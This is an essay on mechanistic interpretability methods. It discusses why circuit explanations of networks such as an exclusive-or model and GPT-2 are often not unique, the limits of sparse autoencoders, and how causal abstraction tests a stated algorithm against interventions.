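More interventions help us choose between explanations only if the explanations predict different results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on exclusive or, a logical function with four possible input combinations that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, the units in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logical operations in about 536 consistent ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

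A toy network with a single job may exaggerate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several functions at once, the networks had fewer possible explanations, at least up to four functions. But larger networks had more, and Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real language model, GPT-2. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, they searched for sets of connections that could do the "Mary and John" task with everything else switched off. After finding one set, they penalized the search for reusing its connections. The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each gave the right name every time. The researchers concluded that such redundancy is part of the model's normal operation, unlike the backups that matter only after damage.

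This may go too far. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections the sets share are crucial or other parts of the model interfere with the second set. The search may also have assembled a working circuit from parts that the intact model uses differently.

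Yavuz found a similar but smaller overlap problem. He could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. In one model, four of the 12 were enough to turn "Scar" into "Simba". In 3 of the 10 questions where patching the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it.

Switching from neurons to features doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder may learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at once, so it may learn the nine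 even if the six are more basic.

Leask and colleagues found features that combine several others, including one for Einstein that they could break down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. If steering with the Einstein feature changes an answer, the experimenter can't tell from that result alone whether the part for scientists or the part for Germany was responsible. Smaller autoencoders aren't always better, because they missed some information altogether. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

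The most prominent activity may not be the most important either. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network trained to make two independent yes-or-no judgments, one simple and one complicated. It made both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the answers, the simple judgment accounted for more than half of the variation in activity and the complicated one for only about 5 percent. When researchers compared the network with others, it looked very similar to one trained only on the simple judgment and very different from one trained only on the complicated one.

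One cause is that networks tend to learn simple things first, and what they learn first takes up more of their activity. This could affect sparse autoencoders too, since ignoring a faint pattern may barely worsen their reconstruction of the activity. An experimenter could show that the faint pattern matters by removing it and watching the complicated judgment fail, but would first need a reason to look for it. Testing the network's behavior is the easiest way to discover that it makes two judgments.

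### Testing a stated algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more demanding way to use interventions. The researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each step to activity in the network, and checks whether changing that activity has the effect the algorithm predicts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) puts the resulting claim in a different class from the usual claim in patching and ablation studies, which is that some component supports a behavior.

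Suppose a researcher thinks that a network that adds three numbers first adds the first two and then adds the third, and that certain units hold the intermediate sum. The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 7, saves the activity of those units, and copies it into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the units now carry 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the units instead hold the sum of the last two numbers, 5 + 7 = 12, it should output 1 + 12 = 13. If they hold only the first number, it should output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Zeroing the units might produce a wrong answer in all three cases, but the researcher can tell the cases apart by copying the activity.

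The score is the share of answers, over many such swaps, that match the algorithm's predictions. A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is the right one. Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms on their exclusive-or network and found perfect matches for both, with 159 ways of assigning steps to units.

Networks with a known mechanism can show how serious this problem is. A tool called Tracr turns a human-written program into the weights of a network, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method recovers the program. This applies the idea behind the microprocessor study to the kind of system the methods are meant for. Chen and colleagues object that such benchmarks assume each task has one correct circuit. That assumption holds for the compiled network, whose circuit was specified in advance, but it may not hold for a network that learned the task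 by itself and has many redundant parts. A method that can't recover a known program deserves little trust, but recovering one is only a minimum test, and a method that passes may still give wrong results on GPT-2.

### Where does the algorithm come from?

Causal abstraction needs an algorithm to test, and Méloux and colleagues say that no systematic method exists for choosing the candidates. Defenders of the behavior-first claim can reasonably say that choosing them depends on studying behavior. To propose an algorithm for answering questions about *The Lion King*, a researcher has to know what counts as an answer, which questions the model gets right and how it goes wrong. Before examining any neurons, Yavuz checked which questions each model could solve and noticed that the typical mistake was to stop at the intermediate answer. That mistake matches the change he later produced by patching.

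But researchers can also discover algorithms from sources other than behavior. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found a network that adds hours by a midpoint method, which few people would have proposed from watching it add correctly. Behavior also can't always distinguish between candidate algorithms. The full behavior of exclusive or fits in a four-row table, yet Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that produce it.

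Richer tasks make behavioral evidence more informative. The accuracy scores for the two GPT-2 circuits show only that both gave the right name. If the whole model often failed on sentences with three names, and only one of the circuits failed on the same sentences, that circuit would be the better explanation. Such a test requires a more careful study of what the model does, but no new way of intervening.

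Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. The reply is fair when the explanations agree about every case that matters. But explanations that match on the tested prompts can still disagree about new ones, and people usually want an explanation because they can't test everything.

Easy intervention therefore removes one reason for putting behavior first, because choosing the wrong neurons no longer wastes much effort. But it strengthens the objection that causal findings don't amount to understanding, since a laboratory could now collect a million facts like the one about the capital-city neurons. To learn what those neurons do, researchers need to state an algorithm and find a pair of prompts that could prove it wrong. Both steps require a precise description of the behavior,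 but researchers can write that description before or after the first hundred patches.
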